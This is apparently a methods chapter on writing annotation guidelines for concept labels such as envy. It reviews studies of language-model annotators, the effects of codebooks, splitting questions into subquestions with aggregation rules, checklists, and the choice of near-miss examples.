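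Even a carefully rewritten guideline may leave part of a concept unclear. *DETECT* (Korobeynikova, Battisti et al., 2025) revised a rubric for judging simplified German texts because its definition of simplicity was vague and it treated simplicity and faithfulness to the original as rising together. With the new rubric, agreement among three experts reached an alpha of 0.75 for the total score, compared with 0.32 in an earlier English study that used the old one. The texts and raters were different, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the rewrite. The scores within the new study are more informative, because the experts' alpha was 0.78 for preserving meaning but only 0.37 for simplicity.

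### How one team defined envy

For each of the four concepts they probed, Abdelwahab and colleagues drafted a definition from the features they thought essential. They then asked GPT-4o for texts with and without the concept but did not show it the draft. This was sensible, because a model that had seen the draft would probably have produced texts that fitted it.

Next, the researchers independently relabelled the texts, using both the draft definition and their intuition. This showed them which features they were using but hadn't written down. They added those features to the definition, removed features that had proved irrelevant, and settled on a final version after two or three rounds.

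They ended up defining envy as resentment or discontent at an advantage that someone else appears to have, when the envious person lacks that advantage and either wants it or feels a need to get it. Requiring discontent rules out plain admiration, and requiring that the person lacks the advantage rules out most jealousy over a partner, which is about losing something one already has. The word "appears" means the definition also covers envy of a neighbour who is secretly miserable.

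Some texts are still unclear under this definition. In another positive example, the speaker wants to wear someone else's Olympic gold medal while the crowd cheers. The speaker plainly lacks the medal and wants it, but the reader has to guess whether the speaker feels any discontent.

The researchers then checked how well people agreed and how well GPT-4o applied the definitions:

| Concept | Texts labelled by hand | Annotators | Texts left after filtering | Model's accuracy |
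|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 397 | 4 | 360 | 98% |
| Envy | 500 | 4 | 471 | 93% |
| Investigation | 500 | 1 | No filter reported | 92% |
| Democracy | 600 | 1 | No filter reported | 92% |

The four annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 for both ambition and envy. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement like Cohen's kappa but works for more than two annotators. Investigation and democracy have no such figure, so the 92% for those concepts only shows that the model usually agreed with one person.

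### What the filter hides

Annotators could flag a text as borderline. The researchers kept a text if all four annotators gave the same answer and no more than one flagged it. They also kept it if three annotators agreed and none of those three had flagged it. These rules removed 37 of the 397 ambition texts (9%) and 29 of the 500 envy texts (6%).

The filter makes sense for checking whether the model gets settled cases right, because a tied vote gives no correct answer to compare against. However, the accuracy figures then exclude the unclear cases, the ones a guideline is supposed to settle. If the model's answers on all the removed texts counted as wrong, accuracy would fall from 98% to about 89% for ambition and from 93% to about 88% for envy. If half counted as right, accuracy would be about 94% for ambition and 91% for envy.

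The model went on to label the full envy dataset of 15,350 texts, from which nobody had removed the unclear cases by hand. If 6% of these texts were as doubtful as the ones the filter removed, around 900 labels would depend on how the model resolves borderline cases, which the check didn't examine. Leaving such texts out of a dataset can also cause drift. The filter still keeps texts on which one of the four annotators firmly disagreed.

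Other features of the study probably raised the figures above what ordinary texts would give. The prompt for positive texts asked GPT-4o to make the concept obvious, and the prompt for negative texts ruled out any connection to it, even its opposite. The annotators were graduate students and summer interns working with the research group, so they may have shared unwritten conventions, like the original coders of the summit statements. A score above 90% was also partly guaranteed, because the researchers refined the model's prompt until it reached that level.

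### Does a model follow the guideline or its own notion?

One positive example in the democracy dataset is a remark that "perhaps the online community could decide." The written definition describes a system of governance with equal rights, the rule of law and accountable leaders, but the remark mentions none of these. GPT-4o may have accepted the text because it fits a looser, everyday idea of democracy. For most texts, the definition and the everyday idea give the same answer, so high accuracy doesn't show which one the model used.

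*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with news reports in which one political actor does something to another. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters sorted the actions into 15 categories. The distinctions can be subtle. For example, a hunger strike is a threat when the activist announces it, a protest when it takes place, and a concession when the activist ends it.

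The researchers measured performance by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all categories. It was 0.457 when the models received only the category names, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with a fuller codebook that added examples, notes on boundaries and rules for commonly confused categories. When the models only had to separate cooperation from conflict, the full codebook raised the score from 0.893 to 0.914. So written rules helped most where the names alone left the boundaries unclear, although we can't tell from the study which of the additions helped.

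He and colleagues then changed the codebook in ways that shouldn't affect a careful reader. Reversing the order of the categories changed 21.2% of the answers, but accuracy only rose from 0.619 to 0.625 because about as many answers became right as became wrong. The stable accuracy would do little to reassure a researcher who needs the label of each text.

In another test, they shuffled the category names so that each name had a different category's definition, and scored the models on whether they followed the definitions. Every method they tried did badly, with F1 scores (weighted by the size of each category) between 0.064 and 0.191. For example, the shuffled codebook used the name "aid" for threats, but a model given a report that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree still answered "threaten".

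The prompts behind this result were contradictory, so it isn't strong evidence that the models ignored the definitions. The researchers had renamed the entries without updating the general instructions, which still described several categories by their original names. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the test can't separate the influence of a familiar word from the effect of conflicting instructions. When they replaced the names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", the models scored 0.566 with short definitions and 0.519 with the full codebook. With one labelled example per category and no definitions, they scored 0.152, which suggests that the definitions helped considerably.

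Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, using three political datasets and ten rearrangements of the definitions. On protest reports, the small model Mistral-7B gave the original category for 56% of the texts and the one that matched the rearranged definitions for 11%. For party manifestos, the figures were 30% and 3%. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B followed the rearranged definitions for about a quarter of the texts in two of the datasets but for none of the manifesto sentences. Further training on human labels made the models stick more closely to the original categories but did not reliably make them better at following definitions.

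Halterman and Keith designed seven tests of this kind. Some check basic abilities, such as whether a model can name the category when given its definition word for word. A harder test adds an arbitrary rule that a category does not apply if the text discusses an elephant, and adds a sentence about elephants to the text. The answer should change only when both additions are present. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did poorly on this test, and both also did worse when the category names were neutral or shuffled.

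Other results from their study are consistent with this. After the researchers removed the other parts of the codebook, Mistral-7B scored higher with the category names alone than with both names and definitions. It also labelled a sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook explicitly excluded education from that category.

These findings are a good reason to test a model annotator, but they don't show that guidelines are useless. Most of the models were small, and the shuffling tests required them to do something unusual, such as calling threats "aid". A researcher who sharpens a question about envy is moving the boundary of a familiar concept, and Mishra and colleagues note that their test doesn't cover new boundaries.

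Mamaev and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Under the Crowd Counting Consortium's stricter 2024 rules, for example, all three models stopped labelling a report of nurses picketing a hospital as a protest, and each cited the exclusion of striking workers' pickets. Before labelling, the models also correctly answered at least 48 of 50 questions about what the protest and assassination definitions required. That check is worth copying, though a model that passes it may still misapply the definitions when labelling.

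For the envy question, the most useful test is a set of texts where the guideline conflicts with the everyday meaning of the word, such as "so envious!" as a compliment and complaints about an unfaithful partner. The researcher needs to report results on these texts separately, because if they make up 4% of the corpus, a model that ignores the exclusion rules and gets everything else right will still score 96% overall. The researcher can also replace "envy" with a neutral name throughout the prompt and see how many answers change. Many changes would suggest that the model relies on the word, although they could also mean that the definition leaves out something useful that the word conveys.

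### Finding out whether the guideline is at fault

When a model's answer differs from a human label, the guideline doesn't always need rewriting. For each common type of error, Tai and Li propose reading five of the texts where it occurred, or up to ten if the cause is unclear, and checking which answer the written rules support.

| What the reader finds | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
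| The rules clearly support the human label | The model | Improve the prompt or change the model |
| The rules clearly support the model, or similar texts have different human labels | The human labels | Check the labels |
| The rules are incomplete, unclear or contradictory, but the existing definition shows how to fix them | The guideline | Rewrite the rule |
| An answer would require a criterion that the definition doesn't contain | The concept is undecided | Make a decision about the concept |

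They rewrite a rule only if the same problem appears in most of the texts they read, and then test the new version on texts they didn't use to diagnose the problem. This helps avoid rules that fit only the examples that prompted them. In both codebooks they studied, the revisions reduced the targeted errors in the new texts. Some revisions helped two different models, but the effects of others depended on the model, so a guideline tuned to one annotator may need retesting with another.

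The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. Suppose annotators disagree about a speaker who envies their own younger self. The definition requires an advantage that another person has, so it already excludes this case. If the team forgot to mention it in the exclusion rules, adding it is a repair. If the definition said only "someone", the team would have to decide whether a past self counts. Tai and Li record such cases without changing the codebook. A researcher who is still developing a concept can add a criterion to settle them, but should report it as a change to the definition.

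### One reading or the annotators' own judgement

All this assumes that annotators should set aside their own views and apply the researcher's definition. In 2022, Röttger and colleagues introduced the distinction between this prescriptive approach and a descriptive one. In the descriptive approach, the instructions invite annotators to answer as they see fit, and the researcher treats differences between their answers as information about people's views.

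Prescriptive guidelines suit most probes. A claim that a model represents envy is easier to check if all the labels follow one written definition. Disagreement between labels is also easier to interpret, because it points to a mistake or a gap in the guideline. The drawback is that readers may have a different notion of envy in mind.

The descriptive approach is better when the target concept depends on people's reactions. If researchers are testing whether a model represents how offensive people find a joke, a detailed rule about what counts as offensive would replace those people's reactions with the researchers' own. The same applies to brain studies of whether a story is funny, since a listener's brain presumably responds to what that listener finds funny. Such studies need several annotators per text and should report who they were. Training the probe to predict the share of annotators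 who answered yes would often be better than training it on the majority vote.

A language model is a poor substitute for people here. Its own judgement reflects the notion it learned in training, which may not match the views of any particular group. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* advises against using models as annotators when disagreement between experts is meaningful. Giving a model a question without a definition, as Benara and colleagues did for their brain maps, has much the same effect as asking for its own judgement, even if the researcher only meant to keep the prompt short.

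Mixing the approaches in one set of instructions makes the labels inconsistent. If a guideline lists detailed rules and then tells annotators to use their own judgement for everything else, the labels for clear texts follow the researcher's definition, while those for borderline texts follow personal opinion. Using the approaches one after the other works better. Abdelwahab and colleagues let intuition guide their labels while they were drafting the definitions, then asked annotators to follow the finished versions.

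## Splitting a question into narrower ones and combining the answers

Even with a good guideline, a single yes or no can depend on several judgements. To decide whether a speaker expresses envy, an annotator has to consider what another person has, what the speaker wants and how the speaker feels about the difference. If two annotators disagree, their labels don't show which judgement they disagree about. The researcher can instead ask subquestions, each covering one part of the concept, and combine the answers with an aggregation rule.

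### Choosing the parts and the rule

The rule depends on how the parts relate to the concept.

| Parts | Example | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary conditions | Envy requires an advantage, a wish for it and resentment | All: yes only if every answer is yes |
| Alternative forms | A command can be an imperative ("Shut the door"), a statement ("You will be home by ten") or a question ("Could you shut the door?") | Any: yes if at least one answer is yes |
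| Graded dimensions | Good writing combines organization, word choice and grammar | Weighted sum: add up the answers, counting some more than others |

The envy definition from Abdelwahab and colleagues yields three subquestions:

1. Does another person have, or seem to have, an advantage?
2. Does the speaker lack that advantage and want it?
3. Does the speaker resent it or feel discontent about it?

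For someone who comments "so envious!" on a friend's holiday photos, the answers are yes, yes and no, so the combined answer under the "all" rule is no. For someone afraid of losing a partner, the second answer is no, so the combined answer is also no. For the speaker who dreams of wearing someone else's Olympic medal, annotators would probably disagree only on the third question. The researcher would then know that the guideline needs a clearer rule about discontent, which is useful even if the combined labels are no more reliable than before.

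The aggregation rule also has to cover "cannot tell". Under an "all" rule, one definite "no" makes the combined answer "no", even if the text doesn't answer the other subquestions. If no answer is "no" but at least one is "cannot tell", the combined answer is "cannot tell". Under an "any" rule, one definite "yes" likewise makes the combined answer "yes".

For graded dimensions, *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual formula:

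S = Σₖ wₖaₖ

Here aₖ is 1 if the answer to subquestion *k* is yes and 0 if it is no, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. With equal weights, S is the share of yes answers. To turn S into a yes or no, the researcher must choose a cut-off. With *K* equally weighted subquestions, a cut-off of 1 gives the "all" rule and a cut-off of 1/*K* gives the "any" rule. With a cut-off in between, a yes on one part can make up for a no on another. This is reasonable for writing quality, but a "two out of three" rule for envy would count the friend who admires the holiday photos as envious.

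### How errors accumulate

Every added subquestion is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose an annotator answers each of five subquestions correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. Under an "all" rule, a text that meets all five conditions is labeled correctly only if every answer is right, which happens 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the time. Under an "any" rule, a text that meets none of the conditions is wrongly labeled yes if at least one answer is wrong, which happens 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of the time.

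| Subquestions | True cases found with "all" | True negatives wrongly marked yes with "any" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 86% | 14% |
| 5 | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |

To find 95% of true cases with five conditions, the annotator would have to answer each subquestion correctly about 99% of the time.

Each rule makes the opposite error much less often. With five conditions, a text that fails exactly one gets a wrong yes under "all" only if the annotator misses that failure and judges the other four correctly, which happens about 4% of the time. By the same calculation, "any" misses about 4% of texts that contain exactly one of the five forms.

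For a rare concept, an "any" rule can produce more false positives than true positives. If 50 of 1,000 texts contain the concept, each in one of five forms, the researcher would find about 48 of them but also mark about 215 of the other 950. More than four in five of a probe's positive examples would then be mislabeled.

Real errors are seldom independent, but independence is close to the worst case for an "all" rule. The rule would find 75% of true cases if the five errors never fell on the same text, and 95% if they always did.

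Errors often coincide because of the halo effect, in which an annotator's overall impression influences every answer. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 language models that score essays, found an average leftover correlation of 0.26 between a model's scores on different criteria (range 0.15 to 0.49). Errors that coincide do less damage under an "all" rule, but they also remove much of the reason for splitting, because five answers determined by one impression contain little more information than a single answer.

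### Evidence that splitting raises agreement

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested splitting questions with language models that grade summaries and chatbot replies. In the usual method, G-Eval, a model rates each quality, such as fluency or relevance, on a numerical scale, for example from 1 to 5. CheckEval replaces the rating with a checklist of yes/no questions, such as whether every word is spelled correctly, and the score is the share of yes answers.

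The researchers divided each quality into narrower parts by hand, because models that did this tended to confuse similar qualities such as coherence and fluency. They wrote a few questions for each part. GPT-4o then added variations and more specific versions, and removed redundant or off-topic ones. The final checklists had 20 to 35 questions per quality. Twelve models answered them, including three GPT models and open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters.

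| | Summaries, single rating | Summaries, checklist | Replies, single rating | Replies, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between models (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Agreement between models (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Average rank correlation with human ratings | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Lee and colleagues report an average gain in agreement of 0.45. For all 12 models together, alpha rose by 0.39 on both datasets, but kappa rose by only 0.29 on summaries and 0.11 on replies. For the three best models on replies, kappa rose only from 0.56 to 0.57.

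A yes/no format could raise agreement by itself, since two answers leave less room for disagreement than five. To check this, the researchers converted the single ratings to yes or no. Kappa on summaries rose from 0.19 to 0.28, still well below 0.48, so the format explains only part of the gain there.

The comparison is also weak because CheckEval's agreement figures appear to be for individual yes/no answers, whereas G-Eval's are for whole ratings. Models that agree on most checklist items may still disagree on the combined label, especially under an "all" rule.

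Agreement with human ratings improved most for weak models. On summaries, the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.41 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but only from 0.52 to 0.55 for Mistral-Large, the best model in the study. Splitting questions will therefore probably help a strong annotating model less than the averages suggest.

Lee and colleagues also had three people apply the checklists to 20 summaries. The resulting scores correlated at 0.69 with the original human ratings of the same summaries. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that checklist scores come close to the overall judgement without fully matching it, even when people answer the questions.

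### Asking together or apart

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found no general advantage for splitting. In one of its two tasks, experts and models judged how well chatbot answers followed instructions, first with an overall rating from 1 to 5 and then with yes/no questions about each requirement. The researchers measured agreement between people and models with Kendall's tau, which is higher the more often both put pairs of texts in the same order.

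| Form of the question | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Subquestions asked separately | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Subquestions asked together | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Subquestions asked separately, with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |

The overall rating's higher tau is hard to interpret. The 0.536 measures how well GPT-4o matched people's overall ratings, and the 0.464 measures how well it matched their answers to the subquestions, so neither shows which form better captures whether an answer followed the instructions. Yes/no answers also produce many ties, which lower the highest possible tau. If people's answers split evenly between yes and no and the model's scores have no ties, the maximum is about 0.71 rather than 1.

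The drop from 0.464 to 0.167 is stronger evidence, because the subquestions and the human answers were the same in both cases. When the models received all the subquestions in one prompt, their answers leaned heavily towards yes. On the other task, scoring student essays, asking the subquestions separately usually helped too, but by much less, and it sometimes made the results worse.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this problem rubric interference and proposes that the answer to a subquestion should not depend on which other subquestions are asked with it. A researcher can test this in a pilot by asking about resentment alone, then again alongside the other two envy questions, and counting the answers that change.

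The halo effect is another reason to ask questions separately, and it is why *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does so by default. Asking them together takes fewer prompts, though, and does not always do harm. Lee and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in their pilot, so they grouped related questions in one prompt.

### Complex questions and added examples

The essay results suggest that splitting helps most when the overall question is complicated. Huynh and colleagues used student essays on three topics, each with its own scoring guideline. They also edited the subquestions by adding context and three scored essays, one good, one average and one poor. These are the results for GPT-4o:

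| Topic | Overall rating, original guideline | Subquestions asked together | Edited subquestions, asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.437 | 0.388 to 0.464 | 0.472 to 0.554 |
| 4 | 0.695 | 0.595 to 0.696 | 0.639 to 0.698 |
| 6 | 0.629 | 0.510 to 0.652 | 0.546 to 0.676 |

Topic 1 was the only topic on which every edited subquestion matched human scores better than the overall rating did. Huynh and colleagues point out that the overall guideline for this topic was the most complex, with several criteria that each required difficult decisions. Their explanation is plausible, but it is based on three topics, and the human scores again differ between the columns.

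The edits improved GPT-4o's match on every essay subquestion, compared with asking the subquestions separately without them. The researchers added context and examples at the same time, so the gain can't be attributed to the examples alone. But on topic 1, the edits significantly lowered Llama's match on three of the five subquestions.

The relevance of the examples probably matters. The sample essays addressed the same topic as the essays to be scored and were judged by the same criteria. The examples for instruction following came with different subquestions from the ones the model had to answer, and these examples made almost no difference.

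Explaining the sample essays' scores may also matter. The original overall guidelines contained 10 to 18 sample essays. On topics 1 and 4, where the samples came with explanations of their scores, cutting them to three lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.437 to 0.387 and from 0.695 to 0.687, respectively. On topic 6, where the samples had no explanations, the same cut raised tau from 0.629 to 0.644. The guidelines differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence.

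The question can also be split only for texts on which a model's answers are unstable. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had eight models judge each item ten times and added a checklist only if the judgements varied enough. This significantly improved results in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist type when the models chose the better of two responses, but in none when they scored single responses, which is closer to labelling texts for a probe.

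### Parts that miss something

Splitting can also fail because the parts leave out something the concept requires. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026), models compared an answer with a reference text and decided whether the reference supported it fully, partly or not at all. An answer that was correct but incomplete counted as partly supported. In one design, the model used a single rubric that listed correctness and completeness. In another, it split the answer into separate claims and checked each one against the reference.

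On ASQA, a dataset of questions with several correct answers, the single rubric was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate than claim-by-claim checking for all four models. Half of the answers in this test were deliberately incomplete, and a model that checks each claim can confirm everything in an answer without noticing what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers when checking claim by claim, compared with 46.5% using the single rubric. In a small follow-up test, asking for completeness didn't eliminate the difference.

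When the models instead split the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered each one, they beat the single rubric by 12.5 to 21.3 points. GPT-4.1 now recognized 87% of the incomplete answers. So splitting did very well on the same dataset once the parts covered what the label required.

On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, splitting the answer into claims was 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate than using the single rubric. The difference was statistically significant for two of the four models. The task was to spot a false claim, so a list of the answer's claims was enough.

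The ranking also depended on what the label meant. Zhang relabelled 60 items by hand and accepted nine incomplete ASQA answers as fully supported because what they said was correct. Under these labels, splitting the answer beat the single rubric by one or two items for all three models tested. These differences are small, but they show that researchers have to define the label before they can tell which method is more accurate.

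For envy, this means splitting the definition rather than the text. An annotator who judges a message sentence by sentence may mark no sentence as envy, because the advantage, the wish and the bitterness can each be in a different one. They would find all three by looking for each condition in the whole message.

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when six physicians judged answers to patients' questions, either as a whole or sentence by sentence. Agreement on medical correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for sentences, while agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. A false statement is usually confined to one sentence, but a sentence's relevance often depends on the sentences around it.

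The physicians' data also show that the aggregation rule can change the result. Bologna and colleagues used an "all" rule for correctness, so one incorrect sentence made the whole answer incorrect, and an "any" rule for warnings about risks. Agreement on risk warnings was 0.43 when they compared single sentences, 0.27 when they combined the sentence ratings, and 0.24 for whole answers. They concluded that they couldn't tell whether splitting had helped.

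### Weighing the answers

For graded dimensions, the researcher also has to decide how much each answer counts. Researchers usually weight answers equally, but this can give trivial questions as much influence as important ones. In one CheckEval example, whether a chatbot's reply avoids jargon counted as much as whether its sentences relate to the topic.

Learning the weights from human ratings may not help. When Lee and colleagues fitted weights to a fifth of their summaries, the weighted scores matched human ratings better for two of the 12 models and worse for the other ten. Choosing the subquestions may be a better use of effort. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) concludes that trying out candidate criteria on sample responses is necessary to find the ones that separate good responses from bad and get consistent judgements from different models.

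Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence if the model gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose its score for resentment is 0.9 when resentment is present and 0.1 when it is absent, while its score for longing is 0.6 when present and 0.4 when absent. Resentment then moves the total four times as much as longing. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this effect in models that score responses for training. Converting each probability to a yes or no before adding avoids the problem.

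Huynh and colleagues compared combined essay scores with overall ratings without weighting the criteria. They counted one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as well on every criterion and higher on at least one. This rule, called Pareto dominance, assumes nothing about the importance of the criteria, but it can't rank two essays if each scores higher on a different criterion, or give a yes-or-no answer about a single text.

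The combined answers may differ from people's overall judgement, whatever rule is used to combine them. In the instruction-following task, the same experts gave overall ratings and answered the subquestions, yet the tau between their overall ratings and their shares of yes answers was only 0.534. Furuhashi and colleagues found that about 40% of the items in unhelpful checklists lowered the match with human ratings. Most of the such items they inspected were sensible criteria, so people may have based their overall ratings on other things.

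### From nine facets of sycophancy to three

So far the parts have come from a definition or a list of criteria, but psychologists often start with many possible parts and use people's ratings to decide which belong together. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) does this for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

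They drew nine candidate facets from research papers and dictionaries: agreement, disagreement, uncritical evaluation, deference to authority, hedging, inauthenticity, obsequiousness, over-affiliation and excitement. They then wrote 30 statements for these facets, such as "showed excessive flattery". In the first study, 291 people each read one conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated how much they agreed with each statement, from 1 to 5.

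The researchers then used factor analysis to find groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. Three groups accounted for 38.3% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers kept statements that were strongly linked to one group and only weakly linked to the others, and dropped those that caused statistical problems, which left eight statements.

The chatbots in the first study hardly ever disagreed with users, so ratings of disagreement barely varied and the researchers left those statements out of the analysis. For the second study, they brought back eight statements they considered important to the concept and chose new conversations in which some chatbots had been instructed to flatter the user and others to challenge the user. Another 291 people rated these conversations. "Disagreed with A's points", where A is the user, now had the strongest link to its group of any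 statement, though an analysis of the first conversations alone would have excluded it.

The final scale again had eight statements in three groups. In a third study, with 295 new participants and different conversations, a three-group model fitted the ratings significantly better than a single-group model. Its fit was acceptable by most measures, though one was slightly outside its usual limit.

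| Dimension | Statements | Gap between flattering and challenging chatbots, rated by people | The same gap, rated by models | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supported A's viewpoint; disagreed with A's points (reversed); questioned A's assumptions (reversed) | 1.76 and 1.19 | 2.24 to 2.55 | −0.01 and 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | Showed excessive flattery; appeared eager to please A; prioritized getting in A's good graces | 1.65 and 1.27 | 1.97 to 2.45 | −0.26 and −0.34 |
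| Excitement | Was enthusiastic about the conversation; appeared excited to engage with A | 0.42 and 0.40 | 1.85 to 2.21 | 0.24 and 0.25 |

The separate scores are worth keeping because an overall score can hide opposing effects. In the second and third studies, people trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more, but these effects largely cancelled out in the overall score, whose correlations with trust were only −0.08 and −0.11.

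The published averages fit a simple mean of the eight statements, so excitement makes up a quarter of the overall score. An enthusiastic chatbot that contradicts its user can therefore score as more sycophantic than an equally critical one that sounds bored. Rehani and colleagues suspect that excitement is the least necessary part of sycophancy, but they haven't tested whether any part is necessary or sufficient.

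In a fourth study, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude rated 838 conversations on the scale, and their ratings clearly separated the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones. Rehani and colleagues take this as evidence that models can replace human raters. However, people's excitement ratings differed only slightly between the two kinds of chatbot, while the models' excitement ratings differed about as much as their flattery ratings. A halo effect could explain this, especially since the instructions told the models to rate sycophancy on each statement. The models also rated many more conversations than people did, so some of the discrepancy may come from the conversations themselves.

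Factor analysis shows which statements people rate alike, but it doesn't define the concept. Both the Cambridge and Oxford dictionaries describe sycophantic praise as insincere, yet the final scale leaves out sincerity because statements about it gave inconsistent results in the first study. The three groups describe how people perceive chatbots and needn't correspond to separate representations inside a language model.

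The method works better for graded dimensions than for necessary conditions. The definition of envy requires both another person's advantage and resentment of it, but many texts mention an advantage without any resentment, so answers to the two questions may hardly correlate. Factor analysis could then put the questions in different groups or drop one.

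## Choosing example cases that fix the meaning of a question

Splitting the envy question narrows what annotators have to judge, but they must still decide whether a suppressed sigh counts as discontent. The researcher could define discontent, but the definition would contain other words with unclear boundaries, such as "bitterness". A worked example avoids this problem for at least one text because it gives the answer directly. If the guideline includes the sigh with the answer "yes", annotators know that a feeling this faint is enough.

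Each example also needs a reason that connects its text and answer to the definition. The sigh comes after someone has scrolled through another person's selfies, so without a reason, an annotator could conclude that envy has to involve social media or looks.

### Four kinds of example

A useful set of examples contains a clear yes, a clear no, a text that only just counts and one that only just doesn't. This set is for the envy question and uses the guideline's definition, which requires both a wish for another person's advantage and some discontent about it.

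| Kind | Text | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear yes | "Priya got the corner office. I've wanted it for years, and it makes me sick to walk past it." | Yes | The speaker wants what Priya has and resents that she has it. |
| Clear no | "Priya moves into the corner office on Monday, so please send her post there." | No | The text mentions an advantage, but the speaker shows no wish for it and no feeling about it. |
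| Near miss, just inside | "Good for Priya, I suppose. Some of us will still be sitting by the printer." | Yes | The speaker names no feeling, but discontent is the most natural explanation of the grudging tone. |
| Near miss, just outside | "So envious of Priya's new office! She earned it. I'd love one like that someday." | No | The speaker wants a similar office but is pleased for Priya. |

The clear cases confirm that annotators have understood the question. The near misses show how much discontent is enough for a yes. They also make it harder to answer just by looking for the word "envious", which appears only in a text whose answer is no. All four texts are about an office, so the researcher should add a second set about something else, such as a friend's talent.

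A question with a numerical scale needs an example for each score. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* traces this practice to behaviorally anchored rating scales, which psychologists introduced in 1963 for human raters.

### Why clear cases leave the boundary where it was

In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, a lenient annotator marks the 200 borderline texts yes and a strict one marks them no. Both already label the other 800 correctly, so even if the guideline included all 800 as examples, the annotators would still disagree about the same 200.

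Researchers can easily make this mistake by taking examples from a validated dataset, since validation often removes the disputed texts. For instance, the envy texts that passed Abdelwahab and colleagues' filter are a poor source of near misses, and the texts it discarded would be more useful.

A near miss is more informative because at least one of the two annotators would have labelled it wrongly. If the 200 borderline texts differed only in how strong the envy was, an example labelled yes near the middle of the range and another labelled no just below it would settle how to label nearly all of them. Real texts differ in other ways too, so a single pair settles fewer.

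*MarginSel* (Ambati, Lester and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. The method first asks a model which labels might fit each text. When the model then has to label a text, the method shows it examples that had the same candidate labels. The inspiration is the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the training examples closest to it. The researchers report better predictions across several tasks and model sizes.

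The drawback of a near miss is that the researcher has to decide a borderline case, and that decision changes the definition. For example, a reader who thinks the remark about the printer expresses only tiredness could reasonably object. The researcher should therefore write down the answer and the reason for it before seeing how they affect agreement or a probe's accuracy, and should publish the near misses with the definition. If no reason seems convincing, the researcher should leave the text marked as borderline.

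### Who should write the examples

In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding examples to a criterion. Their benchmark grades long reports by AI research tools against 2,593 criteria written by people. Language models judged whether each report met its criteria, and the researchers compared these verdicts with those of nine experts. The table gives macro-F1 for yes/no verdicts.

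| Tool that wrote the reports | Criterion alone | With short examples | Expanded by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

Examples raised agreement by 1 to 3 points, and expansion by a model lowered it by 19 to 22. The pattern was the same when the models could also answer "partially satisfied".

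The gains are small, perhaps because these examples were brief lists in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study, rather than whole texts with answers. The expanded criteria also contained examples, along with extra qualifications, so adding examples doesn't always help. Sharma and colleagues think the expansion changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria, but they didn't test this. Their explanation is plausible, since some reports that the experts accepted will fail a criterion stricter than the original.

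Models can write useful guidance if it is tested against human labels. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from its mistakes. When it mislabels a text, it finds two similar texts that it labelled correctly, and a model writes a rule that separates them from the mislabelled one. The system discards rules that only one error supports, and keeps a revised prompt only if the prompt improves results on texts with human labels.

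On four text datasets, the system's answer matched at least two of five human annotators 71.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 68.1% without the rules. It fell to 69.5% when the system learned from errors without similar correct texts, and also when the labelling prompt included the rules but not the examples. This suggests that the reason attached to a near miss may matter at least as much as the text.

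The system helped most on the most disputed texts, where no more than two annotators chose the same answer. It beat a version without this learning by nearly 8 points. But two different answers can both count as correct for such a text, so the result doesn't show that the system put the boundary in the right place.

### How examples distort the answers

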